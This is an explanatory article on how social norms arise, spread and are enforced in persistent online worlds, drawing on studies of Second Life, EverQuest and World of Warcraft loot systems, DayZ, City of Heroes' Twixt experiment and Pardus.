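# How norms and values form and change in persistent online virtual worlds

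## What is a persistent virtual world, and what counts as a norm in one?

A persistent virtual world is a shared online place that continues to exist and change when any one user logs off. Users enter it as characters (avatars), meet other users' characters, and act on the same surroundings at the same time. If a player builds a house and logs off, the house remains, and other players may destroy it before the builder returns. Some of these worlds have run for decades, long enough for their residents to develop customs, argue about them and, in a few cases, create something close to a legal system.

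Scholars have not agreed on one definition of a virtual world. Bartle (2003), in *What Are Virtual Worlds?*, defines it as a computer-simulated environment that several people can affect at once and that continues to develop, at least to some degree, when nobody is there. Bell (2008), in *Toward a Definition of “Virtual Worlds”*, emphasizes the people, who must form a lasting network and act through avatars in real time, and writes that such a world "cannot be paused". Nevelsteen (2015), in *Virtual World, Defined from a Technological Perspective, and Applied to Video Games*, tested definitions against 26 technologies and found that existing definitions were hard to apply to newer software. Nevelsteen also remarks that a truly persistent world is nearly impossible to make. In practice, a world lasts as long as its host, the person or company that controls the machine and the software, keeps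 it running.

The oldest worlds consist of text. In MUD (Multi-User Dungeon), which Roy Trubshaw and Richard Bartle wrote in the late 1970s, players typed commands and read descriptions of rooms and whoever was in them. Some later text worlds, such as LambdaMOO, let residents program new objects and places, under administrators called wizards. Online role-playing games added pictures and much larger crowds. In World of Warcraft, players fight monsters and join lasting, named groups called guilds. The game had more than 11 million paying subscribers when *The Best of Both (Virtual) Worlds* (Ducheneaut, Yee and Bellotti, 2010) described research there. The game's owner ran 280 servers in the United States alone, each a copy of the same world with its own population.

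Second Life, the usual example of a social world, has no quests, and residents spend their time building, trading and talking. The line between game and social world is not sharp. Morgan, in *Ethnography on the Cyberian Frontier*, studied Entropia Universe, a game whose currency converts to and from US dollars, and came to find spending $30 on a pair of virtual jeans there perfectly sensible. Ordinary players host private game servers. Anyone can run a copy of Minecraft, a block-building game, and decide who may enter, which has produced many small worlds with similar software and different owners.

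Social virtual reality platforms such as VRChat use headsets to bring people together in virtual rooms, where they talk with their own voices and gesture with their own hands. Bartle distinguishes virtual reality, which concerns how people interact with a simulation, from virtual worlds, which draw people for what they find inside, so a headset alone does not make a virtual world. VRChat is a borderline case of a persistent world because a particular copy of a room usually closes once everybody has left, while accounts, friendships and the room's design remain.

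Match-based games lack a place that outlasts the session. In League of Legends, two teams of five fight over a map for half an hour or so, and the next match starts on a fresh copy of it, usually among different people. Accounts and rankings survive, but changes to the map do not. Bell does not count the racing game Mario Kart as a virtual world because it does not persist, or Facebook because its users do not share a space in real time. Players of match-based games do have norms, but they have less chance of enforcing them on one another, since a player who behaves badly will probably never meet the same teammates again.

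### Code, rules, norms and values

Many online games let strong characters kill weak ones, and beginners' characters are the weakest. Suppose the veterans of one world make a habit of waiting at the gate where new characters arrive and killing them for their few coins.

The host can use code, the software that fixes which actions are possible, to make attacks on beginners have no effect. Nevelsteen reports that Bartle has called a world's automated rules its "physics", a good comparison because a player can no more disobey the code than a person can disobey gravity. The host can instead leave the attacks possible and issue a rule, a written requirement with a penalty such as a week's suspension. Players may also deal with the matter themselves. If word spreads about who has been killing beginners, and guilds turn those players away, the world has a norm, which is a pattern of behaviour that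 members follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. A player's values are what that player holds to be good or important. One veteran may find the killings cruel, another may consider them a useful lesson for the beginner, and a third may see them as only a move in a game.

Any of these can exist without the others. If everybody breaks a rule and nobody minds, there is no norm behind it. A norm can also exist without a rule. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) contrasts legal rules, which state whom they bind and what the penalty is, with social norms, which are often unspoken, have no clear date of origin, and rest on informal sanctions such as gossip, ridicule and ostracism. Bicchieri also distinguishes following a norm from valuing it, since people may follow norms that mean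 nothing to them or that they oppose. If nobody in a virtual world kills beginners, that is not by itself evidence that anybody thinks killing them is wrong.

Norms concern actions that people can control, so once the software blocks the attack, a norm against it is unnecessary. But code seldom blocks every way to do the same harm. A veteran might lure a monster to the gate and let it do the killing, and the players again have to decide whether that is shameful.

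### Two expectations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out Bicchieri's account of what sustains a norm, which has become one of the standard accounts. A person has an *empirical expectation* when they believe that enough of the relevant group behaves a certain way in a given kind of situation. They have a *normative expectation* when they believe that enough of the group expects them to behave that way too, and may punish them if they don't. A social norm exists where people prefer to conform on condition that both expectations hold. How many people count as "enough" varies from person to person. On this account, a veteran spares the beginner at the gate because she thinks that most veterans do, and that most would think less of her if she didn't. If she stopped believing either of these things, she may well go back to killing beginners.

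A habit depends on neither belief. In the encyclopedia's example, people would brush their teeth in the morning whatever their neighbours did. A convention depends on the empirical expectation alone. If a guild always gathers at the north bridge before a battle, each member goes there because the rest will be there, and nobody is tempted to go elsewhere. Driving on one side of the road is also a convention. People are tempted to break a social norm because an individual would often do better by breaking it while everyone else complied.

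Bicchieri shows the difference with a small game that fits the example of the beginners at the gate. Two veterans can each profit from killing newcomers, but both would lose if newcomers stopped coming. The entries rank the outcomes for one of the veterans.

| | No norm, other spares | No norm, other kills | Norm, other spares | Norm, other kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spares beginners** | second | worst | best | worst |
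| **Kills beginners** | best | third | third | second |

Without a norm, killing is the better choice whatever the other veteran does, so both kill and both end up with their third-best outcome. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With a norm, a lone killer faces disapproval and loses partners, so sparing becomes the best reply to sparing, but killing is still the best reply to killing. The new game therefore has two stable states, one in which both comply and one in which neither does. A norm can collapse without anyone's values changing if people stop expecting compliance, as when a large band of thieves settles in an honest town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this account does not explain how a group arrives at one state or the other.

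The same encyclopedia entry describes a rival account by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, in which a norm exists only if a significant share of the group actually holds the supporting attitude and a significant share knows this. The two accounts differ on cases where people misjudge one another. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri's account allows such a mistake to sustain a norm that hardly anyone supports, whereas under the rival account there would be no norm, only a shared mistaken belief that one exists. Bicchieri's account is more useful for virtual worlds because it leaves open whether residents' values match their conduct, which needs to be investigated rather than assumed.

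### Order without law, and shared resources

Much thinking about informal order goes back to *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986), a study of cattle disputes in Shasta County, California. Ellickson interviewed ranchers and farmers there, where the law on stray cattle depended on whether the county had declared an area "open" or "closed" range. The residents mostly ignored this distinction and held that owners were responsible for their animals wherever they wandered. They put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. When someone kept offending, they gossiped about him first and rarely sued. Ellickson attributes this to relationships that covered many matters, from water to the volunteer fire department, and that everyone expected to last. Gossip had little effect on one rancher, who cared little about his reputation among the neighbours. A guild whose members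 play together every night has ties like those in Shasta County, but strangers with disposable accounts are more like that rancher, with less concern for their reputation.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a resource that overuse can ruin, such as a fishery or an irrigation system. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom recalls trying to find the specific rules that made such arrangements last, and giving up because successful groups used very different ones. These groups did share more general features: most of those affected could help change the rules, monitors answered to the users, penalties started very low and rose with repeated offences, and the government recognised the users' right to make their own rules. A later review of over 100 studies found that two-thirds supported this pattern. The last condition is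 the hard one to apply to a virtual world, because the host can change both the rules and the resource overnight.

### Four kinds of evidence

If a norm consists partly of beliefs about other people's beliefs, researchers cannot identify it from behaviour alone. They have four main ways of studying it.

Log data, the automatic record of what every character did and when, offer by far the widest view. Ducheneaut, Yee and Bellotti describe software in which ten World of Warcraft accounts, each cycling through 28 servers, could observe all 280 American ones. Their analysis suggested that a guild's survival depended partly on its size, its internal fragmentation and the density of ties among its members. But the researchers could not tell from the numbers how a particular guild had fallen apart, so they had to log in and talk to its members. Norms are even harder to study this way, because logs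 record what players did but not what they approved of. A log might show that killings at the gate fell by half in March, but not whether the killers had grown ashamed, grown bored or left. Norms also shape behaviour that looks unrelated to them. If a player hunts alone to avoid having to share the spoils, the log records the solitary hunting but not the sharing norm that explains it. Chat logs give better evidence of approval and disapproval, since players scold and praise one another in writing, but someone still has to interpret the words.

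Ethnographers live among the people they study to interpret what those people do. Morgan entered Entropia in August 2011 for about a year of fieldwork and also conducted interviews. On an early visit, a player asked for a taxi, someone answered that a small car would be needed, and everyone in the chat laughed. Morgan did not get the joke. An ethnographer who stays long enough learns to understand such jokes, and also learns which acts make the others go quiet. However, ethnography has limited coverage. As Ducheneaut and colleagues explain, a guild's members may be scattered across the map, asleep on another continent or talking in private messages, and a study of one guild of young men devoted to large-scale warfare reveals little about a guild of relatives who like to explore and chat. Ethnographers also disagree about whether to meet players offline. Critics of online-only fieldwork say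 that it leaves out the social and political setting in which people use the technology. Its defenders reply that residents who know one another only online can't see that setting either, and that the researcher should meet them on equal terms.

Surveys reach more people than an ethnographer can, and they are the most direct way to measure both of Bicchieri's expectations, by asking players how many others in their world kill beginners and how many would think badly of someone who did. A researcher who asks only "Do you think it is wrong?" measures a value, not an expectation. Such answers are also an unreliable guide to conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1934 report by LaPiere, who found that Americans widely expressed hostility to Chinese people but saw them behave tolerantly. Later work on discrimination found that people's beliefs about what society expects of them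 predicted their behaviour better than their own opinions did. Surveys in a virtual world also miss the players who left because of its norms.

None of these methods easily separates cause from coincidence. A natural experiment can, when an outside event changes one condition at a known time or for only some people. Ellickson chose Shasta County because its board had closed the range in one area or another dozens of times since 1945, which let him study whether a change in the law altered what neighbours did. Such events are common in virtual worlds. A host changes the code on a given day, or opens several servers with the same code but different residents. However, hosts tend to change several things at once, and even a clean comparison shows that behaviour changed without showing whether approval changed too.

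Evidence from a game may also fail to hold outside it. In September 2005 a spell in World of Warcraft accidentally spread from character to character like an infection, and epidemiologists saw a chance to learn how people behave in an epidemic. But as Müller, Ghawi and Pfeffer (2023) point out in *Reviewing the potentials of MMOGs as research environments*, players risk their characters' standing, not their lives. Their own study of teams in the strategy game Travian, however, found patterns of communication and performance comparable to those in offline work teams. Results do not always carry over even from one game to another. One group of researchers used a model to draw parallels between how street gangs and World of Warcraft guilds form, but when another group tried an adapted version on EverQuest II, a game of much the same type, it did not fit.

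## Where do the first norms of a new world come from?

When a virtual world opens, its code determines what residents can do, but they have no shared past to help them predict how others will behave. They bring habits from offline life, many of which still work. The code also creates new problems that they have to resolve. Eventually someone does something that no existing habit or solution covers, and people argue about it.

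### Norms carried in from offline life

People who talk face to face keep a certain distance, and they look away when someone comes too close, as strangers do in a lift. These habits may not carry over to virtual worlds, because an avatar has no body to protect and its user steers it with a keyboard and mouse. *The Unbearable Likeness of Being Digital* (Yee, Bailenson and colleagues, 2007) examined whether they do in Second Life.

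Six research assistants spent seven weeks working through Second Life's 688 zones. Wherever they found at least two people interacting, they triggered a script that recorded the position and heading of the 16 nearest avatars and whether each was typing. They skipped places where the activity or the architecture determined where people stood, such as dance clubs, classrooms, casinos and cinemas. This produced 417 snapshots, from which the researchers extracted all 835 pairs of avatars standing within 3.66 metres (12 feet) of each other, an established estimate of how far social distance extends.

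The "gaze sum" measures eye contact between two avatars. It adds the number of degrees each avatar is turned away from the other, so if one is turned 8 degrees away and the other 40, the sum is 48. A sum of 0 means the two are looking straight at each other, and 360 means they are standing back to back.

| Pair | Average distance | Gaze sum indoors | Gaze sum outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two male avatars | 2.36 m | 158° | 122° |
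| Two female avatars | 2.34 m | 127° | 128° |
| One of each | 2.09 m | 121° | 121° |

Yee and colleagues emphasize that male pairs stood farther apart than female pairs, as they had predicted from offline research, but the gap was two centimetres. Mixed pairs differed clearly, standing about 25 centimetres closer together than the others, although under the theory they should fall between male and female pairs. The offline pattern is also doubtful, since only 27 of the 110 studies in a review they cite supported it. Male pairs did avoid facing each other, but only indoors.

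The link between distance and gaze is a better sign of transfer. According to equilibrium theory, people try to keep intimacy at a comfortable level, so they look away when they stand too close. Avatars in Second Life did face each other less the closer they stood. But the correlation was only about 0.10, so distance accounted for roughly 1 percent of the variation in gaze. Some pairs also came from the same encounter, since a group of four people yields six pairs. The researchers could not tell first meetings from weekly ones, and they recorded the avatar's gender, which may differ from the user's.

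The Psychologist reports an experiment by Doron Friedman and colleagues that avoids some of these difficulties. They programmed an avatar with no human user to walk up to people in Second Life, and most of those people backed away. Because the researchers caused the approach instead of waiting for one, it is easier to believe that people were reacting to closeness.

Neither study shows that keeping one's distance was a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Users might have backed away out of habit, and nobody asked residents whether they thought badly of avatars that crowded them. Still, a shared habit could plausibly develop into a norm. If most newcomers keep their distance, each soon learns to expect it of the others and notices anyone who doesn't.

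Players can carry a habit into a new world only if the software allows it. Text worlds displayed no faces or bodies. In *Cultural Formations in Text-Based Virtual Realities*, Reid (1994) drew on session logs, players' emails and newsgroup discussions to argue that, without physical cues, players had to invent new codes of behaviour to understand one another. For instance, they found ways to put into writing what a body would have expressed. Reid also describes how players treated these worlds as if they were real places and kept many conventional social patterns.

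### Problems that the code creates

The best-documented invention of this kind is about how to share loot. EverQuest, an online role-playing game that opened in March 1999, had two dragons that only a large party could kill. Each left a few valuable items when it died, far fewer than the number of people who had helped kill it. Later games kept the pattern. In World of Warcraft, 25 players might spend an evening on a raid, an organised attack on such monsters, and see two or three items from a kill. The game's code binds many of these items permanently to the first character who takes them, so players can't share them, or sell them and split the money.

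The games included settings for assigning loot, such as letting anyone grab it or having a single "master looter" hand it out. Gran and Reinemo report in *Dragon Kill Points* that most players found these mechanisms inadequate for fights that needed more than 15 people. When anyone could grab the loot, some players did, and this soon became known as "ninja looting". Verhagen and Johansson (2009) write in *Demystifying guilds* that most guilds have rules against ninja looting and that the most likely penalty is ostracism. But a ban on grabbing does not settle who should get the item. Rolling dice for it is quick, but may give the best sword in the game to someone who joined yesterday.

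In 1999, the EverQuest guild Afterlife devised a points system for dividing items among its members. Members earned Dragon Kill Points for being present when the guild killed a boss (a powerful monster). When an item appeared, the interested member with the most points could take it in exchange for some or all of those points. Other guilds adapted the system, and some let members bid for items.

Suppose 25 players kill a dragon, each earns 10 points for it, and three of them want the sword it drops. One took part in twelve earlier kills, one took part in six, and one is new. None of the three has spent any points before.

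| | Veteran | Regular | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance before the raid | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Balance after the kill | 130 | 70 | 10 |
| Bid for the sword | 40 | 65 | 10 |
| Balance after the auction | 130 | 5 | 10 |

The regular wants the sword badly and spends 65 points on it. If the same players kill another dragon next week, the newcomer will have 20 points and can outbid the regular, who will have 15. The veteran doesn't get the sword but keeps 130 points for something else. The guild can't reach a fair result on a single night when 22 or 23 of the 25 players must leave with nothing, but the points allow it to share items fairly over months.

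The software did not enforce such a scheme, so the master looter could still keep the sword. Guilds typically kept the accounts on websites outside the game, and members could spend points only within the guild and lost them if they left. The scheme worked as any social norm does, because members expected one another to respect the balances and expected trouble if they did not.

The points ended several old quarrels. Players who had attended for months no longer lost items to a beginner's lucky roll. When a disappointed member accused officers of favouring their friends, the officers could show the member a points balance. Nobody had to plead with a guildmate to give up an item, because items were allocated by points.

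They also started new quarrels, most often over inflation. In the example, 25 raiders together earned 250 points and the guild took back 65. If that happened every week for twenty weeks, members would hold 3,700 more unspent points, most of them in the accounts of those who attended most often. A newcomer who earned the same 10 points a week as everyone else would never catch up and would get only the items the regulars didn't want. Some guilds dealt with this by making the system zero-sum. When a player in a raid of 25 bought an item for 50 points, the guild divided those points equally among the whole raid, 2 to each, so the total never grew.

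Bidding led to collusion. If three priests are the only players who can use a certain robe, they can privately agree to take turns winning it for one point, which saves their points for items that other people want. Prices also depended on how many players of each type a guild had, which Gran and Reinemo call distortion. With eight warriors and one druid in the raid, swords become expensive and the druid's staff costs almost nothing, although the guild may need all nine players. Members also hoarded points for famous items and passed up modest improvements, so useful equipment went to waste and the group stayed weaker than it could have been.

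A disagreement about what fairness meant underlay these technical troubles. According to Gran and Reinemo, committed players tend to think it fair that someone who has saved enough points can count on getting an item, while casual players want an element of chance because they would otherwise never get anything good. Gran and Reinemo designed a compromise for the World of Warcraft guild Blotslauget. Each interested player rolls a die with as many sides as that player has points, and the winner gives up a percentage of their balance, perhaps 25 percent for a rare item and 50 percent for a better one. Someone with twice another player's points is three times as likely to win. The system reduces the advantage of wealth less than it might seem to. If only the veteran with 130 points and the newcomer with 10 rolled for an item, the newcomer would win less than 4 percent of the time.

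Guilds soon used the points to reward good behaviour as well as to distribute loot. Members could earn them for arriving on time, staying late or brewing potions for the raid, and Verhagen and Johansson list the loss of points among the penalties for serious misconduct. Mark Silverman and Bart Simon argued in 2009 that the points were a technology of surveillance. Drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that people under constant observation come to discipline themselves, they concluded that the points, the guild hierarchy and the repetitive labour of the game together produce the "power gamer", who plays like a diligent employee. They also thought that such players undermine the world of work by turning it into a game. Moberly (2010), in *Commodifying Scarcity*, disputes this more hopeful conclusion, arguing that World of Warcraft sells players a fantasy version of the economic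 relations they already live under. The practice of docking points supports the claim about surveillance, but whether the players were subverting office work or rehearsing it is a matter of interpretation, and neither side offers a measurement that would decide it.

### Arguments over hard cases

Loot raises the same problem after every kill, so players can handle it with bookkeeping, but other situations vary too much for that. In DayZ, an online survival game set in a country overrun by zombies, players search for food, weapons and medicine, and any stranger they meet may help them or kill them. A character who dies loses all equipment and starts again in a random place. The code permits robbery, betrayal and killing as well as rescue, so players have to judge each encounter for themselves. Many later posted on the game's official forum to describe what they had done and ask whether it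 had been right.

Cristofari and Guitton (2014), in *Surviving at Any Cost*, studied these discussions using the 50 most recent relevant threads with at least ten posts from between April and October 2013. Of the 2,036 posts in these threads, 639 discussed how one should behave, and from these they identified 60 distinct norms, including that killing in self-defence is acceptable and that betrayal is unacceptable. Most norms could not be paired as simple opposites, because the players distinguished between what is obligatory, permissible, permissible but frowned upon, and unacceptable.

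Sixty-five percent of the norms were "in character", meaning that they concerned how one survivor should treat another inside the story. The rest were "out of character" and concerned the players themselves, for example whether an act was fair play. An act can break one kind of norm but not the other. A player who robs a starving survivor may have wronged that character but given the other player an exciting evening. Somebody who kills the same player repeatedly spoils the game, even though the killings break no in-character norm.

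In a separate sample, Cristofari and Guitton examined 149 harmful acts that players had described. The players expressed at least some guilt about 120 of them. They expressed guilt more often about killing someone directly (84 percent of cases) than about leaving someone to a probable death, for instance by taking all their supplies (65 percent). They justified 69 of the acts by their usefulness and 34 by emotion, typically panic.

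These percentages do not describe DayZ players in general. The researchers chose posts that raised the possibility of guilt and excluded those that called killing fun or dismissed ethics as out of place in a game. The people who wrote the selected posts had also posted 384 times on average, against about 30 for ordinary forum members. Cristofari and Guitton infer from the prevalence of in-character talk that players were so immersed that they would probably behave much the same way in a real catastrophe. This goes well beyond the evidence, since speaking as one's character may simply be how people tell stories on such a forum. The researchers reply that some players reported making amends, which suggests genuine feeling, but players reported this after only 18 of the 149 acts, and it too rests on their own word.

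The 60 norms are also limited evidence because they are statements about what people ought to do. They show normative expectations, but give little evidence of whether anyone expected compliance. Cristofari and Guitton found a clear gap between how players acted and how they judged their actions afterwards. Some of the 60 may have been norms only on the forum, where players faced no threat from armed opponents. The researchers did not follow players back into the game to see whether a thread had changed what they did next.

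Cristofari and Guitton judged that the norms of DayZ players differed little from those of ordinary life, even though the game rewards theft and murder. Players seem to have arrived with a general disapproval of killing, found that it was easy and often profitable in the game, and used the forum to work out the exceptions. If so, they were mostly adapting old norms to the game through argument rather than creating new ones.

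### Efficient, accidental or imposed?

The norms that take hold may be the ones that serve a community best. Techdirt's *The Subtle Economics Of Private World Of Warcraft Servers* describes loot systems as a "marketplace of institutions", in which players converge on the rules that benefit them most. The history of loot points gives this view some support. The idea spread from guild to guild, and from EverQuest to other games, without any company requiring it. Guilds facing small challenges generally used dice and turned to formal accounts as their raids grew, as one would expect if players do bookkeeping only when it is worth the effort. They also kept trying to fix the system's faults, through zero-sum accounts, weighted dice and, later, sales of loot for in-game gold.

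But convergence was incomplete. Nearly a decade after Afterlife's invention, Gran and Reinemo still counted five systems in common use: plain dice, bidding, fixed prices, zero-sum accounts, and a ranked list in which whoever receives an item drops to the bottom. Each did well on some criteria and badly on others. Gran and Reinemo rated a sixth system, their own, best in nearly every respect, though they had not yet tested it in user studies. If the problem had one efficient solution, guilds playing the same game should have been abandoning the alternatives. A system that keeps veterans loyal may also leave newcomers poor, so it is unclear whose benefit to count.

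The code made some system for sharing loot necessary but did not determine which one. Several survived side by side, so accident may have influenced which ones guilds adopted. Guilds in later games still counted "dragon kill points" for monsters that were not dragons, because the first guild to use the system had been hunting two dragons. The name is a trivial inheritance. It is harder to establish whether guilds also inherited the preference for points over, say, a ranked list, because nobody can rerun EverQuest's first year with a different guild in the lead, although researchers can run such repetitions with groups of AI agents.

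There is more evidence that norms are imposed than either Techdirt's market or the accident of a name would suggest. Under fixed prices, the raid leader sets the price of every item. Some guilds that used dice weighted the rolls by seniority so that veterans would not lose out to new members, and inflation has the same effect without a vote. Verhagen and Johansson recount a case, recorded by the researcher T. L. Taylor, in which a leader imposed a norm within a few minutes. A World of Warcraft raider stepped too close to a monster, which attacked and nearly killed the whole group. The raid leader was using an add-on program that displayed how threatening the group had become to the monster, and so could see what had set it off. The leader announced that anyone who did it again would face a penalty. Before the program existed, nobody could have detected the mistake reliably enough to punish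 it.

Members who disliked such a leader could join another guild, which limited what leaders could impose. The points weakened that limit because anyone who left lost their whole balance, and the longest-serving members had the most to lose. The DayZ forum had no comparable leader or currency, so its users could state a norm against betrayal but could not take points away from a traitor as a raid leader could. Of the 586 users who took part in the 50 threads, 366 appeared in only one, so the norms there did not come from a small circle of regulars.

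## How do newcomers learn the norms, and what happens to people who break them?

The players who first devise a norm know why it exists and whom it applies to. Players who arrive later have to work this out, often from hints and scoldings, and many never do. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Social Norm Awareness and Norm Compliance in Online Games*, surveyed 1,093 people about an online game they each played regularly. About a third said they were unsure of its social norms.

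Huang and colleagues found that social presence, the sense of being among other people, significantly increased players' awareness of a game's norms. So did "learning routines", their term for learning from the player community and instructional support. Greater experience with the game had no significant effect. Players who were more aware of the norms also tended to comply with them more, and the researchers conclude that many players break norms because they do not understand them.

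This fits Bicchieri's account, since a player who spends hundreds of hours fighting monsters alone learns little about what other players do or approve of. However, the survey relies on self-reports, so it may count players who are confident but wrong as knowing the norms. Some of the unsure third may also have had good reason for their doubt, since players of one game can disagree about its norms for years, as they did about loot.

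### Strangers and guilds as teachers

Ethnographic accounts help explain why newcomers learn so little from experience alone. David Myers, a professor who studies games, spent four years playing City of Heroes, in which players create superheroes or villains. Beginners usually met other players in "pickup groups" of up to eight people, most of them strangers. Because of a quirk in the code, some missions went faster if the group was large at the start. Advanced players therefore privately invited beginners to fill the empty places, then removed them a few minutes later without explanation. A beginner could easily take this for a punishment, although they had broken no norm. According to Myers, new players eventually learned from such episodes to avoid groups of strangers.

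They moved to supergroups, the game's guilds, which had up to 75 members who knew one another. Leaders decided whom to admit, promote and expel, and set rules that ranged from very loose to very strict. A newcomer met the same people every week, and they had a reason to correct mistakes rather than find a replacement. But supergroups were unstable, often because their leaders burned out, so newcomers could lose the people teaching them just as they were settling in.

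Some of the teaching was indirect. Advanced players held costume contests for beginners and awarded prizes on a whim. The software had no function for such contests, and winning gave no advantage in combat, but beginners who took part learned who ranked above whom.

Players can be harsh when they correct someone who breaks a norm. *The Prospect of Social Norms as a Governing Mechanism of Virtual Worlds* (Long, 2012) gives the example of healers, characters who can restore other players' health. Many games have a norm that a healer in a team should only heal. No official rule requires this, but healers who join the attack face stigma and verbal abuse. A beginner who gets shouted at for hitting a monster learns both the norm and the penalty for breaking it.

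### The Twixt experiment

Myers also found out what happens to a player who knows a norm and keeps breaking it. He followed the written rules of City of Heroes exactly but ignored the customs that players had added to them. This was an unusual version of the experiments that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described in 1967, in which he and his students violated everyday conventions to see how people restored order.

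In the second half of 2006, the game's designers opened Recluse's Victory, a zone where advanced heroes and villains competed to capture six of seven fortified positions. Myers's hero, Twixt, had a power that pulled an opponent to him. If he used it while standing next to the robot guards at the heroes' base, the guards instantly destroyed the villain, who reappeared at the far end of the map. Players called this "droning". Twixt also pulled villains into groups of computer-controlled fighters. Players considered both tactics forbidden, by custom and after long discussions on the game's forums. The game's code allowed both, and the moderators did not act when Twixt's opponents asked them to ban him.

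Myers played this way for about a year on three servers, and the reaction was similar on each. According to Kotaku, players began with gentle warnings. When these failed, they complained to the moderators and then to everyone else on the forums. They called Twixt ignorant, childish or malicious, and said he had no skill. After he posted the game's combat records, several players listed as his victims denied that he had beaten them. For long stretches everyone in the zone, heroes included, wanted Twixt killed, and players who helped him had to explain themselves. Some people threatened him with violence. The Escapist reports that users accused him of racism and paedophilia and tried to find and publish his name and address. It also reports that the game's publisher, NCsoft, tried to stop the abuse but could not fully control it. Myers often had to switch off his chat channels, which also prevented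 him from making peace with anyone.

His own supergroup expelled him about three months after he adopted these tactics, when he droned a respected member who was playing as a villain. He had known some of the members for years, and none of them later made up with him.

These penalties did not stop Twixt, but they appear to have strongly deterred other players. Myers reports that players who relied on the same power changed their style or left the zone, and that teleporting of every kind declined. A few players copied Twixt's tactics, but they normally had a group's support, and Myers saw nobody else keep it up alone. He did not publish before-and-after counts of teleports, so this account rests on his observation.

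Myers concluded that the players were defending their social order for its own sake and suppressing the individual play through which people discover what a game allows. In *Play Redux is Solo-Play*, a review of Myers's book, Wirman writes that one of the book's main concerns is that social norms threaten the natural selfishness of play.

Many players thought Myers had merely provoked the reaction he described. A commenter in the forum thread *'Twixt'?* said he had discovered that people who behave like jerks get treated like jerks. The blog post *Transgressive Behavior* made the case in more detail, quoting the stock phrases Twixt used to mock opponents and the long lists he posted of players he had killed. If people hated the gloating, the experiment shows little about norms against teleporting. The post also argued that Myers had the game's rules wrong. He had written that victims of droning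 lost nothing, but players killed by computer-controlled enemies normally lost experience points. A later addition to the post conceded that drones might be an exception.

In *Myers (Twixt) Behavioral CoX Study*, a player posting as DarkMaster took that difference in penalties as a sign that the game itself treated losing to a player differently from losing to a machine. On this view, Twixt was exploiting a loophole, and players treated him as they would anyone who did so. Myers replied that droning was not typical of his play. In a typical tally, which excluded anyone killed by drones or other computer-controlled characters, he had defeated 24 villains, died once and captured 84 positions.

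The expulsion helps to separate some of these explanations. The supergroup's leader told Twixt that the member he had droned did not care about the computer-controlled fighters or the lost experience, only about the drones. The grievance was about the breach of custom rather than the resulting losses, and it came from people who had previously liked him. Elsewhere, it is hard to tell whether players were reacting to the gloating or the teleporting. To separate the two, Myers would have needed one character who droned people politely and another who gloated but fought in the accepted way. The three servers were not independent trials either, because the same man played the same way on each, and Twixt's reputation followed him through the forums.

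### Friendly and hostile acts in Pardus

Myers's account follows one offender, while *Emergence of Good Conduct, Scaling and Zipf Laws in Human Behavioral Sequences* (Thurner, Szell and Sinatra, 2012) uses log data on an entire society. That society was one of three separate universes in Pardus, a browser-based science-fiction game in which players fly spaceships, trade, form alliances and go to war. The researchers recorded what players did to one another during the universe's first 1,238 days. Of the 34,055 players who performed or received at least one action, they analysed the 1,758 who had performed at least 1,000.

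They sorted eight types of action into friendly and hostile. The counts are for the 1,758 players.

| Friendly act | Number | Hostile act | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a private message | 5,607,060 | Attacking a player or their property | 558,905 |
| Trading | 393,250 | Marking someone as an enemy | 64,444 |
| Marking someone as a friend | 82,941 | Removing a friend | 26,471 |
| Removing an enemy mark | 20,165 | Placing a bounty on someone | 9,914 |

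A bounty is money that any player can collect by attacking the person named or damaging their business. A victim too weak to strike back can use one to pay a stronger player to do it.

The researchers calculated transition probabilities to see how players respond to one another. The probability that action Y follows action Z is the number of times Y came directly after Z, divided by the number of times any action came directly after Z. They used only pairs in which a player received an action and then performed one. If a player receives 50 hostile acts, performs an action directly after each one, and 12 of those actions are hostile, the probability of a hostile act after a hostile one is 12/50, or 0.24. The researchers then repeated the calculation on randomly shuffled sequences, which preserve how common each action is but remove any link between one action and the next.

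Thurner and colleagues found that players were more than ten times as likely to commit a hostile act after receiving a hostile act as after receiving a friendly one. The probability was 0.27 after a hostile act and 0.02 after a friendly one, compared with 0.10 in the shuffled data.

Some of this is probably reciprocity, but the calculation ignores whom the second act was aimed at. A player who is attacked and then attacks somebody else counts toward the 0.27 as much as one who hits back. Wars would also raise the figure, since both sides give and receive many hostile acts in a short time. The categories also do not separate offences from sanctions. If a trader responds to a bully's attack by putting a bounty on the bully, and a third player collects it, the log contains three hostile acts, two of which enforce a norm against bullying.

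A bigger gap is that the researchers counted every message as friendly, because very few passed between declared enemies. Insults and threats, which made up most of what Twixt endured, would therefore count as friendly if sent in private messages, as would a patient explanation of how things are done. Messages account for 83 percent of the actions in the table. Together with trades and friendship marks, they bring the friendly share to about 90 percent, which supports the "good conduct" in the paper's title. Without messages, 57 percent of the remaining actions are hostile.

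The full sequences show little sign of immediate punishment. After a player did something hostile, the next event was no more likely than usual to be a hostile act against that player. But punishment could easily come later. *Virtual social science* (2018), a review of the Pardus research, explains that most actions require points that regenerate slowly, so the typical player logs in about once a day, uses them up within minutes and leaves. A victim may not learn of an attack until the next day, after the attacker has done several other things.

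Over longer periods, hostility did converge on particular people. *Analyses of a Virtual World* (Holovatch, Mryglod and colleagues, 2016) reports that players with many enemies were the most likely to gain more, and that enemy marks, attacks and bounties usually went unreturned, whereas friendship and trade were usually mutual. A player whom dozens mark as an enemy, and who marks few of them back, resembles Twixt. Only the two players concerned can see an enemy mark, so people could not have copied a public blacklist. The marks alone cannot show whether they heard about an offender through gossip or were each attacked separately.

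### Why hostile players had shorter lives

Thurner and colleagues also found that players whose hostile acts outnumbered their friendly ones had shorter lives in the game, averaging 2,528 actions compared with 3,909 for the rest. The averages imply that this group was only about 4 percent of the sample, or about 75 people. Lifetimes varied widely in both groups, so many hostile players outlasted many friendly ones.

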